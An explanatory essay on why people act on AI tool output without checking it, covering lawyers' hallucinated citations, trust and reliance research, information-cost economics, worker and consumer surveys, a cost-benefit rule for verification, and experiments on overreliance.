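# Information costs and the decision to trust automated tools without checking them

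## What it means to rely on a tool without checking it

An automated decision tool is software that produces an answer, score, recommendation or action on which a person or organisation then acts. Examples include chatbots that find legal precedents and programs that score loan applicants. People often act on the output without checking it, and without knowing how the tool works or how often it fails. One possible reason is the cost of information, meaning the time, attention and sometimes money it takes to find out whether an answer is right. A busy person may decide that checking is not worth the trouble.

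On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Bloomberg Law reported in *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) that the motion contained AI "hallucinations", which are false statements that a language model produces as fluently as true ones. Lawyers on the other side found the errors and, according to the news site Legal Cheek, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, apologised to the judge on 18 April.

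Before the filing, someone at the firm had to decide whether to use the tool's answer as it stood. The firm's office manual requires lawyers to check every AI-generated answer and citation independently before anything goes to a court. Canadian Lawyer reported in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that Dietderich admitted the firm had not followed its own protocols and that its ordinary citation checking had also missed the errors.

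Smaller practices have the same trouble. A New York appeals court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm, and the lawyer admitted that he had not verified the AI research before filing it (Loudon, 2026, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*). New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT invented police testimony (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

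### Trust and reliance

All anyone observed is that these lawyers relied on the tool, although in everyday speech we would say they "trusted" it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output. Trust is the belief or attitude that the tool will perform well, and it is one of several causes of reliance.

The distinction is central to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is exposed to harm. Her beliefs about a machine shape her trust in it, her trust shapes whether she intends to rely on it, and she acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because turning it on takes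 more effort than it saves.

A person can also rely on a tool's output while holding no opinion of the tool. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing authorities that an AI tool had made up. The local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute, was in a position to rely on the tool in this way. He took responsibility for the errors, and the judge sanctioned only the other two.

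Some researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. Lee and See prefer to call it an attitude, because anyone who equates trust with use will mistake the effects of workload, or of an operator's confidence in her own skill, for effects of trust.

### Too much reliance and too little

People can rely on a tool too much (overreliance) or too little (underreliance). Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring a tool's output when using it would have given a better result. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

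Researchers who study AI advice usually say that a person relies on it appropriately if she accepts the AI's correct recommendations and rejects its wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this definition leads to contradictions. Suppose people with AI advice do better than people alone, but worse than the AI alone. They would apparently have done better by following the AI more often, so they relied on it too little. Yet when researchers sort the same people's mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong recommendations, and conclude that these people relied on the AI too much.

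The usual definition is flawed because it judges a decision by how it turned out. Someone who follows a tool that is nearly always right will occasionally be wrong, but the error alone does not make following the tool a bad decision. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. When a person and the AI disagree, siding with the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would is overreliance, and siding with it less often is underreliance. They also weigh mistakes by their consequences, since it hardly matters whose answer a person picks if both are about equally likely to be right.

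Their definition assumes a person who already has her own answer, but a lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents usually has none. She can accept the chatbot's answer or spend time checking it. In her case, "overreliance" can mean accepting a wrong output, or accepting an output unchecked when checking was worth the effort. If she files a citation without looking it up and it happens to be real, she has accepted no error, but she may still have skipped a check she should have made. Sullivan & Cromwell almost certainly overrelied in both senses.

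Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the tool is, overall and from case to case. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a tool's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Even a person whose overall level of trust is right can have what they call poor resolution, which means that large differences in capability produce only small differences in her trust. For example, she may feel much the same about a tool that fails one time in three and a tool that fails one time in a thousand.

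Trust can also be too general, which they call low specificity. A lawyer might be right to let a chatbot tidy her prose but wrong to let it supply her citations. If she has a single level of trust for the whole product, she will trust it too little for the prose and too much for the citations, even if that level is right on average. Trust can also be too general over time, if it stays the same when a change in the situation makes the tool better or worse.

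### Knowing the answer and knowing the tool

A user may not know whether the answer in front of her is right, and she may also not know how reliable the tool is in general. Learning each takes separate effort.

Checking, or verification, is how a user finds out whether a particular answer is correct. It takes time, attention, fees and anything else she gives up to do it. To check a legal citation, she has to find the case and read enough of it to see whether it supports the argument. She has to do this again for each new citation the tool produces.

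Reliability information is knowledge about the tool as a whole. Lee and See sort it into performance (what the tool does and how dependably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and for what use). This knowledge can help a user judge many answers, but it may be hard for one user to get. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) argue in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies disclose information about their models selectively, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI, for instance, names broad categories of ChatGPT's training data but withholds the composition of the dataset.

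A person can know that a tool makes errors without knowing whether a particular output is correct, and the reverse is also possible. Sullivan & Cromwell gives its lawyers access to generative AI only after they complete two training modules, and it tracks completion. According to Dietderich's letter, quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the modules warn of fabricated citations and inaccurate quotations, and tell lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Despite this training, the check on this motion failed. Conversely, someone who looks up a single citation and finds it accurate knows that the citation is good, but has learned very little about how often the tool invents them.

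The warning was also a rather crude guide to reliability. A lawyer told to "trust nothing" still does not know how often the tool fails, or which of forty citations to check first. If she checks thirty and finds them all sound, she might reasonably start to doubt the warning.

The difference affects which remedy is likely to work. Guo and colleagues point out that a person with wrong beliefs about a tool's accuracy may need only to see its accuracy figures. Someone who has the right beliefs but still chooses badly in an individual case may instead lack the motivation to process the information in front of her, and better incentives or a clearer display may help more.

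### Why ignorance can be reasonable

The idea that it can be sensible to leave some things unchecked long predates chatbots. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) examines how buyers search for a good price. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. A buyer could have visited every dealer, but each visit takes time and on average saves less than the one before. In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A second quote saves the buyer 25 cents on average, and a third saves another 12.5 cents. She should stop when the time needed to get another quote is worth as much to her as the money she expects it to save.

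Some ignorance always remains at that point. Stigler compared it to subzero weather. People can pay to keep its effects bearable, but it would be wasteful to pay to remove them all. He also wrote that a buyer who has found a good seller keeps going back with "no more than occasional verification", and he defined this continued custom as goodwill. A person who has stopped checking a chatbot's answers is in a similar position. The comparison is limited, though, because whether an AI tool's answer is right is a question of quality. Stigler wrote about prices and deliberately left out the quality of goods, which he considered harder to analyse.

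Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, had already applied similar reasoning to voters. He called the result rational ignorance, which means staying uninformed because information costs more than one expects it to be worth. In Downs's account, even free information has a cost, because absorbing it takes time. The expected benefit is tiny, since studying the parties benefits a voter only if her one vote decides the election. Most citizens therefore do best to stay ignorant of politics, even if the wrong government would leave them much worse off.

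Unlike Downs's voter, a lawyer who checks a doubtful citation can affect the result, because if it is false she can remove it before the judge sees it. Downs's argument applies better to testing how reliable the tool is overall. He noted that citizens benefit from a well-informed electorate whether or not they helped to inform it, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. A careful test of a chatbot's error rate would likewise benefit all its users, but anyone who ran it alone would do all the work.

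Economists had already distinguished goods that buyers can judge before purchase from goods they can judge only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third kind, called credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot readily judge even after use. In car repair, the usual example, the driver can see that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment.

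*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the field, opens with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part is easily obtained evidence that he replaced something, and a driver who understands engines can also see whether it was broken. Expertise makes checking easier, which may be why, in a Swiss study cited in the survey, the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations.

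Errors in AI answers vary a good deal in how easy they are to detect. Anyone who searches for an invented court case will find that it does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it. A client who settles a lawsuit on an AI tool's advice may never learn whether the advice was good, because nobody sees how the trial would have gone.

Models of credence goods usually concern an expert who can profit by cheating, whereas a chatbot can be wrong without anyone having intended it, so some of their conclusions don't carry over to chatbots. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models a customer who can pay to verify an expert's recommendation, and finds that cheaper verification does not always help her. She gains only when the cost of verification is between two extremes. If it is prohibitively expensive, she wastefully rejects recommendations, and if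 it is free, the expert captures the whole benefit. That result depends on an expert who sets prices with the customer's checking in mind, so we can infer little from it about an employee using software that her firm has already bought.

### Two explanations for the missing check

According to the cost explanation, people skip checks because checking isn't worth the time and effort to them. A lawyer weighs, perhaps without putting it into words, the time a lookup would take against the chance of an error and the damage it would do. If this is right, she will check more when lookups get quicker, when she learns that the tool is less reliable than she thought, or when more is at stake. Skipping a check is then not a mistake, even if the answer turns out to be false, as long as her beliefs about the tool were reasonable.

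The bias explanation is that people skip checks they would have been better off making. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching and judging carefully. If this explanation is right, making checks easier or raising the stakes will change behaviour less than it should, because people do not properly weigh the effort or the stakes.

The false citations in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion would look the same whether bias or the cost of checking explained them. Some facts suggest bias: it takes minutes to find out that a case does not exist, the firm had plainly warned its lawyers, and its reputation was at stake. But the cost explanation also fits. This was an emergency motion, so a lawyer short of time had to take those minutes from something else, and she may have expected the firm's citation checkers to catch whatever she missed.

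Both the cost explanation and the bias explanation are easy to stretch too far. An economist can explain any skipped check by assuming a hidden cost, such as tedium, so a test of the cost explanation is only worthwhile if it measures that cost separately and examines whether behaviour follows it. A critic with hindsight can likewise attribute any accepted error to bias. The two explanations can also be hard to separate in one person. She may weigh costs sensibly but start from a wrong idea of how often the tool fails. Information about the tool's reliability might then change her behaviour more than a faster lookup would.

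## How often people check

The cost explanation and the bias explanation both assume that people often skip checks. Most of the evidence on how often they do comes from surveys, whose results appear to conflict largely because the questions differ. Nearly nine in ten engineers say they verify what AI tools give them, yet two-thirds of employees in a worldwide study have used AI output without evaluating it. Someone who usually checks can truthfully answer yes to both "do you check?" and "have you ever not checked?"

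### What workers report

In a survey on 1 September 2026, the law firm Kolmogorov Law asked 500 employed Americans who use AI tools for work how often they independently verify an AI answer before acting on it or passing it along. According to The Conway Daily Sun's *Two-thirds of workers don't always check what AI tells them*, 35% said always, 33% usually, 26% sometimes, and 6% rarely or never.

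Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults in December 2025. Of these, 40% said they review AI output every time, 25% most of the time, and 17% only when something seems off, while 18% usually trust it as it is. The company announced that 35% "rarely or only occasionally" review output, apparently by adding the last two groups together. That is misleading, because people who review output when something seems off are checking selectively. It is also unclear whose habits the percentages describe, since 59% of the sample had not used AI tools for work at all, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026).

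In the largest study, KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Euronews, 2025). In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 66% of employees say they have used AI output without evaluating it, and 56% say they have made mistakes at work because of AI. The 66% includes both employees who skipped a single check and employees who never check.

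The surveys roughly agree on how many workers always check. The share who do not always check is 65% in Kolmogorov Law's sample, 60% in Resume Now's and 66% in KPMG's. So roughly a third to two-fifths of workers say they check everything, and most of the rest say they check at least sometimes. *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026) says in its headline that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them, which is hard to reconcile with any of these results.

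*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Fifty-six of them used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly for clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, these regular users estimated that they check 70.3% of the AI-generated text line by line against the source information before it enters a patient's record, but their estimates varied widely.

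Thirty-six of the 56 had at some point found an error that could have affected a patient's care. They reported checking 74.1% of the text, and the others 63.5%. Perhaps finding an error made them more careful, as the cost explanation predicts. But people who check more will find more errors, so the difference could appear even if nobody had changed their habits.

Clinicians who trusted the tools more reported checking less, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.31, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). Surveys of trust are therefore a poor substitute for surveys of checking. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees. A manager with that much trust in AI might still have someone check every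 figure.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. However, critical thinking is broader than checking, since it also includes tasks such as deciding what to ask for.

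Respondents to a survey by the AI vendor UnlikelyAI estimated that employees in their organisation spend 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and another 2 hours 30 minutes "verifying, checking or redoing" its output, Onrec reports. These are guesses about colleagues, and the second figure includes time spent redoing work as well as checking it. But if the estimates are even roughly right, workers as a group are not simply accepting whatever the tools give them.

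### What consumers report

Outside work, people seem to check less. F-Secure, which sells protection against online threats, surveyed 1,500 people in the US and UK in April 2026, of whom more than a thousand used AI chatbots. *AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 29.9% of users say they regularly check the answers, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. Yet 89.5% accept that checking is at least partly their own responsibility. F-Secure has a commercial interest in making chatbots look risky, and its main figure, the 70.1% who check "only sometimes, rarely, or never", combines people who sometimes check with those who rarely or never do.

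When F-Secure asked users why they don't question an answer, 47.3% said they leave it alone if it sounds right, and only 21.8% said they don't always have the time or energy to check. When it asked what stops them from checking, the most common reply was that they had no reliable source to check against (37.5%), followed by the answer already looking good enough (34.4%). Only 19.2% said checking takes too long.

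Having no reliable source is an information cost, and possibly a large one, because the user would have to find an expert or learn enough of the subject to judge for herself. Answering "I have no reliable source" therefore fits the information-cost explanation as well as answering "it takes too long" does, although F-Secure infers that effort is not the main constraint.

"It sounds right" is harder to classify. Reading an answer for plausibility takes little effort, but it probably misses many chatbot errors because they are fluent. Stopping there is reasonable if the user mistakenly believes that wrong answers usually sound wrong, but it looks more like automation bias if the user knows that this check misses many errors.

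In F-Secure's data, how many kinds of task people use chatbots for matters more than how often they use them. Among people who use them for many kinds of task, 41.4% rarely or never check the answers, compared with 25.8% of people who keep to certain kinds of task or to simple ones. F-Secure also measured how readily users accept answers. Acceptance was 12.4 percentage points higher among daily users than among weekly users, but only 1.6 points higher again among those who use chatbots several times a day. The difference between users who keep to low-stakes tasks and those who use chatbots for many kinds of task was 31.1 points.

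F-Secure suggests that using chatbots for many things may lead people to trust them equally on recipes and medical symptoms, an example of what Lee and See call low specificity. It also points out that the causation could be reversed. People who already checked little may have noticed fewer failures and so felt free to use chatbots for more things. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

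### What browsing records show

People may misremember how often they check, so records of what they did are useful. The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its search results, these people clicked a link inside the summary on about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

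Readers may have checked some of the 99% of summaries that drew no click. A reader may already know part of the answer, or compare the summary with the results listed beneath it without opening any of them. Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking. A click shows only that the reader opened the page. Logs from coding agents, which ask users to approve their actions, have a similar weakness, because an approval does not show whether the user read what they approved.

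Even a reader who opens the source may not learn whether the answer is right. The Conway Daily Sun reports that the company Oumi analyzed Google's AI summaries for the New York Times. Oumi rated 91% of the answers as accurate, but judged that 56% of the summaries cited a source that did not support what they said. So a reader who follows the link will often find a source that does not support an accurate answer.

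In a consumer survey published by the radio station Q92.3, 46% of AI users said that they manually check the sources an AI tool cites. That is far higher than Pew's 1%, but the two figures are not comparable, because the survey counted people and Pew counted visits. The 46% is also a rough guide at best. If everyone saw a hundred summaries and clicked on a source in one of them, the click rate would be 1%, and everyone could truthfully say that they sometimes check sources. To measure how far people overstate their checking, researchers would have to survey the same people whose behaviour they record.

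### Why the figures disagree

Some respondents' own survey answers show that they overstate how often they check. Of the 173 people who told Kolmogorov Law that they always verify AI answers, 40% also said they had accepted an answer they suspected was wrong. A few may have started checking every answer only after a bad experience, but many must have meant something like "normally" when they said "always". The 173 also reported work problems caused by wrong AI answers about as often as the whole sample did (32% against 30%).

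F-Secure's respondents were also inconsistent. While 35.5% said they rarely or never check, only 30.9% said they had ever relied on an answer without checking it. People who rarely check must have relied on unchecked answers, unless they never rely on the answers at all. The small difference in wording changed the result, perhaps because people find it easier to admit to a general habit than to a particular lapse, or because they don't think of reading a chatbot's answer as relying on it.

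The word "check" also covers very different amounts of work, from a quick calculation to a clinician's line-by-line comparison of a discharge summary with the patient's notes. The engineers' figure comes from a survey of over 400 engineering professionals and students by the website Omni Calculator (Allwork.Space, 2026). Of those asked how they verify, 52% do a quick manual calculation and 29% consult textbooks or manuals. A quick calculation might catch a misplaced decimal point but miss a wrong assumption about the load on a beam. Among F-Secure's users who check, 76.8% search online, but one in five ask the same chatbot again, which may well repeat the mistake and leave them more confident in it.

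Checking has no natural end. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on this point. A person writing a document can usually tell when it is finished, but a person checking one doesn't know whether it contains an error or what form the error might take. Two workers who each say they checked a report may therefore have stopped at very different points.

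Differences in who answers probably matter too. Kolmogorov Law and Resume Now both found their respondents through Pollfish, an online survey platform, and Kolmogorov Law did not weight its results to match the wider workforce. At the Romanian hospital, 46% of the staff invited returned the questionnaire, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Epoch AI's July 2026 survey of AI at work used a panel recruited by sampling postal addresses, which reduces self-selection bias. That survey was about which tasks workers hand over to AI, but a similar panel would be a good place to ask about checking.

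### Selective checking and neglect

We could not tell even from an accurate average whether people check sensibly. Suppose an AI tool drafts 100 letters for a clinician and ten of them contain a serious error. She checks 70 letters and catches every error in those. She would report checking 70% however she chose them. If she chose at random, she would on average catch seven of the ten errors. If she is good at spotting risky letters, she could catch all ten. If she checked only short, simple letters, she could miss every one.

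Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish selective review from complacency in their data. Their question was also ambiguous because it asked about a percentage of text. A clinician who fully checks seven letters in ten could give the same answer as one who checks 70% of every letter, perhaps the doses and diagnoses, and skims the rest.

The surveys also don't settle whether people check more when the stakes are higher. F-Secure claims that people check no more when a question is sensitive, but it publishes no figures for checking by type of task. In Kolmogorov Law's survey, 64% of the 113 people who use AI for legal, financial or compliance questions do not always verify its output, almost the same share as in the whole sample. But the question covered all their use of AI at work, so some of them may check every legal answer but not routine emails.

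Checking selectively also works only if people can tell which outputs are risky. The 17% in Resume Now's survey who review output when something "seems off" can catch obvious errors. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which the AI-written ones contained more errors than the physicians' own, largely because they left things out. A summary can read well even if it omits a diagnosis. Clinicians would do better to decide which drafts to check by the kind of document and the harm an error could do than by how the draft reads.

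To separate selective checking from neglect, researchers would need to record whether the user checked each output, how thoroughly, what was at stake, and how likely an error seemed beforehand. They would also need an independent reviewer to go through every output, checked or not. The unchecked outputs will contain fewer and less serious errors than the checked ones did before correction if the user selects well, but the two groups will be about equally bad if the user is neglectful. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend part of this, namely independent review of the documents and a comparison of checking with trust, workload and type of task.

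Researchers could get an answer sooner by planting errors in practice documents, some trivial and some dangerous, and seeing whether people catch more of the dangerous ones. But a clinician who reliably picks out her riskiest drafts may still check too few of them. Whether she checks too few depends on how long another check would take and how much harm it would likely prevent.

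## When checking one answer is worth the cost

A check is worth making if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. For a bookkeeper who runs her own practice and uses an AI tool to classify her clients' expenses, the decision depends on four quantities. The tool's reliability, r, is the share of its answers that are right. The loss, L, is what she loses when she acts on a wrong answer. The detection rate, d, is the probability that a check finds an error when there is one. The checking cost, c, is everything she gives up to check one answer.

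If she accepts an answer unchecked, it is wrong with probability 1 − r, so on average she loses (1 − r) × L. If she checks it, she pays c for certain. She also still loses L whenever the answer is wrong and her check misses the error, which happens with probability (1 − r) × (1 − d). The check therefore saves her (1 − r) × d × L on average, and it pays when

(1 − r) × d × L > c

Suppose a wrong entry costs a user $200 to fix, and a check catches 80% of errors and takes ten minutes, which she values at $10. If the tool is right 95% of the time, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8, less than the $10 it costs, so she should skip it. If the tool is right 90% of the time, a check is worth $16, so she should make it. She breaks even when the tool is right 93.75% of the time. At 99%, a check would be worth making only if a wrong entry cost more than $1,250.

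Over 1,000 entries, the 95% tool makes 50 errors, so accepting everything costs her $10,000. Checking everything also costs $10,000 in time, and her checks miss ten errors, which cost another $2,000. She is $2,000 better off if she never checks, even though she knows about 50 of the entries are wrong.

This simplified calculation ignores false alarms, in which a check casts doubt on a right answer. It also treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to the average loss, but someone who could be ruined by a single large loss may sensibly spend more than that average to avoid it.

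### Better tools get fewer checks

Checking a tool's output is worth less the more reliable the tool is. A user who follows the rule will stop checking once the tool is good enough, and will then miss any errors it still makes. The table shows what happens to the bookkeeper over 1,000 entries.

| Tool's reliability | Wrong answers | Cost of accepting everything | Cost of checking everything | Errors that get through under the cheaper policy |
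|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | $20,000 | $14,000 | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | $10,000 | $12,000 | 50 |
| 98% | 20 | $4,000 | $10,800 | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | $2,000 | $10,400 | 10 |

When she replaces the 90% tool with the 95% tool, her total cost falls from $14,000 to $10,000, but the number of uncaught errors rises from 20 to 50. The number falls back to 20 only when the tool is 98% reliable. Since she bears the losses herself, she is still better off with the 95% tool. Someone who bore the losses from her errors but gained nothing from the time she saved might prefer that she keep the 90% tool.

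Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as AI quality rises. To test it, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters algorithmic recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI, who put in more effort and spent more time. Those with the better AI may have judged that the extra effort wasn't worthwhile, which fits the cost explanation, or they may have stopped paying attention, which fits the bias explanation.

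People also adjust their effort from one case to the next. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That is sensible under the rule if confident predictions are more often right. But participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgment.

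### Quick checks, thorough checks and uneven risks

The bookkeeper had only one kind of check, but most people can choose between a glance and a thorough review. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical analysis of chains of AI agents, gives a rule for this choice. A more thorough check is worthwhile only if the additional errors it catches, multiplied by the loss from each error, at least equal its additional cost.

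Suppose the bookkeeper can also glance over an entry, which costs her $2 and catches 30% of errors. With the 95% tool, the glance is worth $3, so she should make it. The full check would catch another 50% of errors, worth $5, but it would cost another $8, so she should stop at the glance. With the 90% tool, catching those additional errors is worth $10, so she should do the full check. With the 99% tool, the glance is worth only 60 cents, so she should not check at all.

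So people who only skim an answer may be checking about as much as they should, but this depends on how many errors skimming catches, which may be very few when the text is fluent. According to the same analysis, checking the input also does nothing about errors that arise later. For example, a lawyer who confirms that a case exists and then misapplies it has gained little from looking it up.

Once a check finds an error, someone also has to fix it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand a task to AI and redoes it herself if she detects a mistake. Catching the mistake then saves her the loss minus the cost of the redo. If redoing an entry takes $40 of the bookkeeper's time, a check of the 95% tool is worth $6.40 instead of $8. A check of the 90% tool is worth $12.80, so it still pays. In the model, checking can also get more expensive as it gets deeper,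 because a first look finds the obvious errors and finding the others may take a fresh calculation or an outside expert.

Detection rates are hard to measure, but careful reading seems to raise them. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports on a survey of 116 developers, of whom 99.1% had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read the code more carefully reported this less often (a correlation of −0.53). Only 25% thoroughly read every line before running it, with the share rising from about 10% to 13% among developers with up to seven years' experience to around half among those with eight or more. Experienced developers probably read code faster and spot more in it, which would make checking more worthwhile for them, but they may also have had more trouble from bugs they missed. These findings all rely on developers' memories of their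 own behavior.

Reducing the effort a check takes can also reduce the share of errors it catches. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers more efficiently when they could consult an AI-written explanation, but they missed errors when the explanation recommended a verdict.

A tool's average reliability may not show which answers are worth checking. Suppose the bookkeeper's 95% tool is 98.75% reliable on 800 routine entries but only 80% reliable on 200 unusual ones. A $10 check saves an average of $2 on a routine entry and $32 on an unusual one. If she checks only the unusual entries, she spends $2,000 on checks and loses $3,600 to the 18 errors that remain, for a total of $5,600. Accepting everything would cost her $10,000, and checking everything would cost $12,000.

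She can do this only if she can tell which entries are unusual. People do not seem to be very good at this without help. In one experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could look things up online before deciding whether an AI's answer was right. They did so for 57% of the wrong answers and 48% of the right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the interface showed how uncertain the AI was about each answer, the figures were 53% and 38%, a statistically significant difference. Most of the change came from fewer lookups of right answers, so the display saved effort but did not lead people to check more of the errors.

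### A counting task with two costs

The rule describes what a person should do to keep her total cost down. Researchers have tested whether people behave this way by changing the costs and measuring how people respond.

In *Age-Related Differences in Reliance Behavior Attributable to Costs*, Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) asked 16 adults aged 18 to 28 and 16 aged 65 to 74 to do a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. They varied the cost of an error and the cost of verification separately. They measured reliance as the percentage of trials in which a participant agreed with the aid without doing the task manually. This comes close to directly measuring unchecked acceptance, whether the aid was right or wrong.

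Participants relied on the aid less when errors cost more, as the rule predicts. The verification result is puzzling because, according to the study's abstract, people relied on the aid more when verification cost less. The rule predicts that they would check more and so rely on the aid less. The abstract may be misworded, but as written, only the result for the cost of errors clearly supports the cost explanation.

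Participants also tended to rely on the aid too little. They responded to costs but still did more of the counting themselves than the costs justified. Their behavior shows that people sometimes check too much, although the court cases and surveys might suggest that they always check too little.

Younger adults changed their behaviour more than older adults did when the costs changed. However, *Progress Report Summary* by Rogers, apparently on the same experiment, reports no significant difference between the age groups in overall reliance on the aid. Ezer and colleagues suggest that older adults may have adjusted less because they found it harder to keep track of the changing costs, and recommend that designers state the costs explicitly.

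The results come from 32 people doing a counting task, so they are hard to generalise. The researchers also set the costs, whereas a clinician signing a discharge letter has to estimate the cost of an error. Her estimate may be badly wrong even if she responds to it sensibly.

### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test, with 731 online workers across five studies. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI's suggestion of the right one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate it was, but participants could form an impression from feedback during practice.

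The researchers measured overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Someone guessing at random would accept 25% of them.

To vary how much effort checking took, the researchers used easy mazes of 10 by 10 squares, medium mazes of 25 by 25 and hard mazes of 50 by 50. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a participant could check the suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze. Other participants got the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"), which are much more tedious to follow. In one study the researchers varied the benefit of a right answer by paying a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze.

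| Change | Maze | Effect on overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no explanation | – | +3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Easy | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Hard | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) |
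| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) |
| 50-cent bonus instead of 1 cent | Hard | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |

A negative number means that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect. The numbers are coefficients from a statistical model and, judging by their size, appear to be log-odds. If so, the highlighted path in the hard maze would lower a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion to about 15%, and the larger bonus would lower the same 50% chance to about 28%.

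People accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions when the maze was harder to solve. Highlighting the path reduced this overreliance in the hard maze, where it saved a lot of work, but made no clear difference in the easy one, where people could find the exit themselves. Written directions were no better than no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations may not have reduced overreliance in earlier experiments because they saved people little work. In a reading comprehension task, for example, working through the AI's explanation can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

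In an exploratory study, the researchers made the AI's errors extremely obvious by turning the highlighted path blue after it crossed a wall. Participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each, so the result is based on about 45 decisions. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that people will follow an AI whatever they see.

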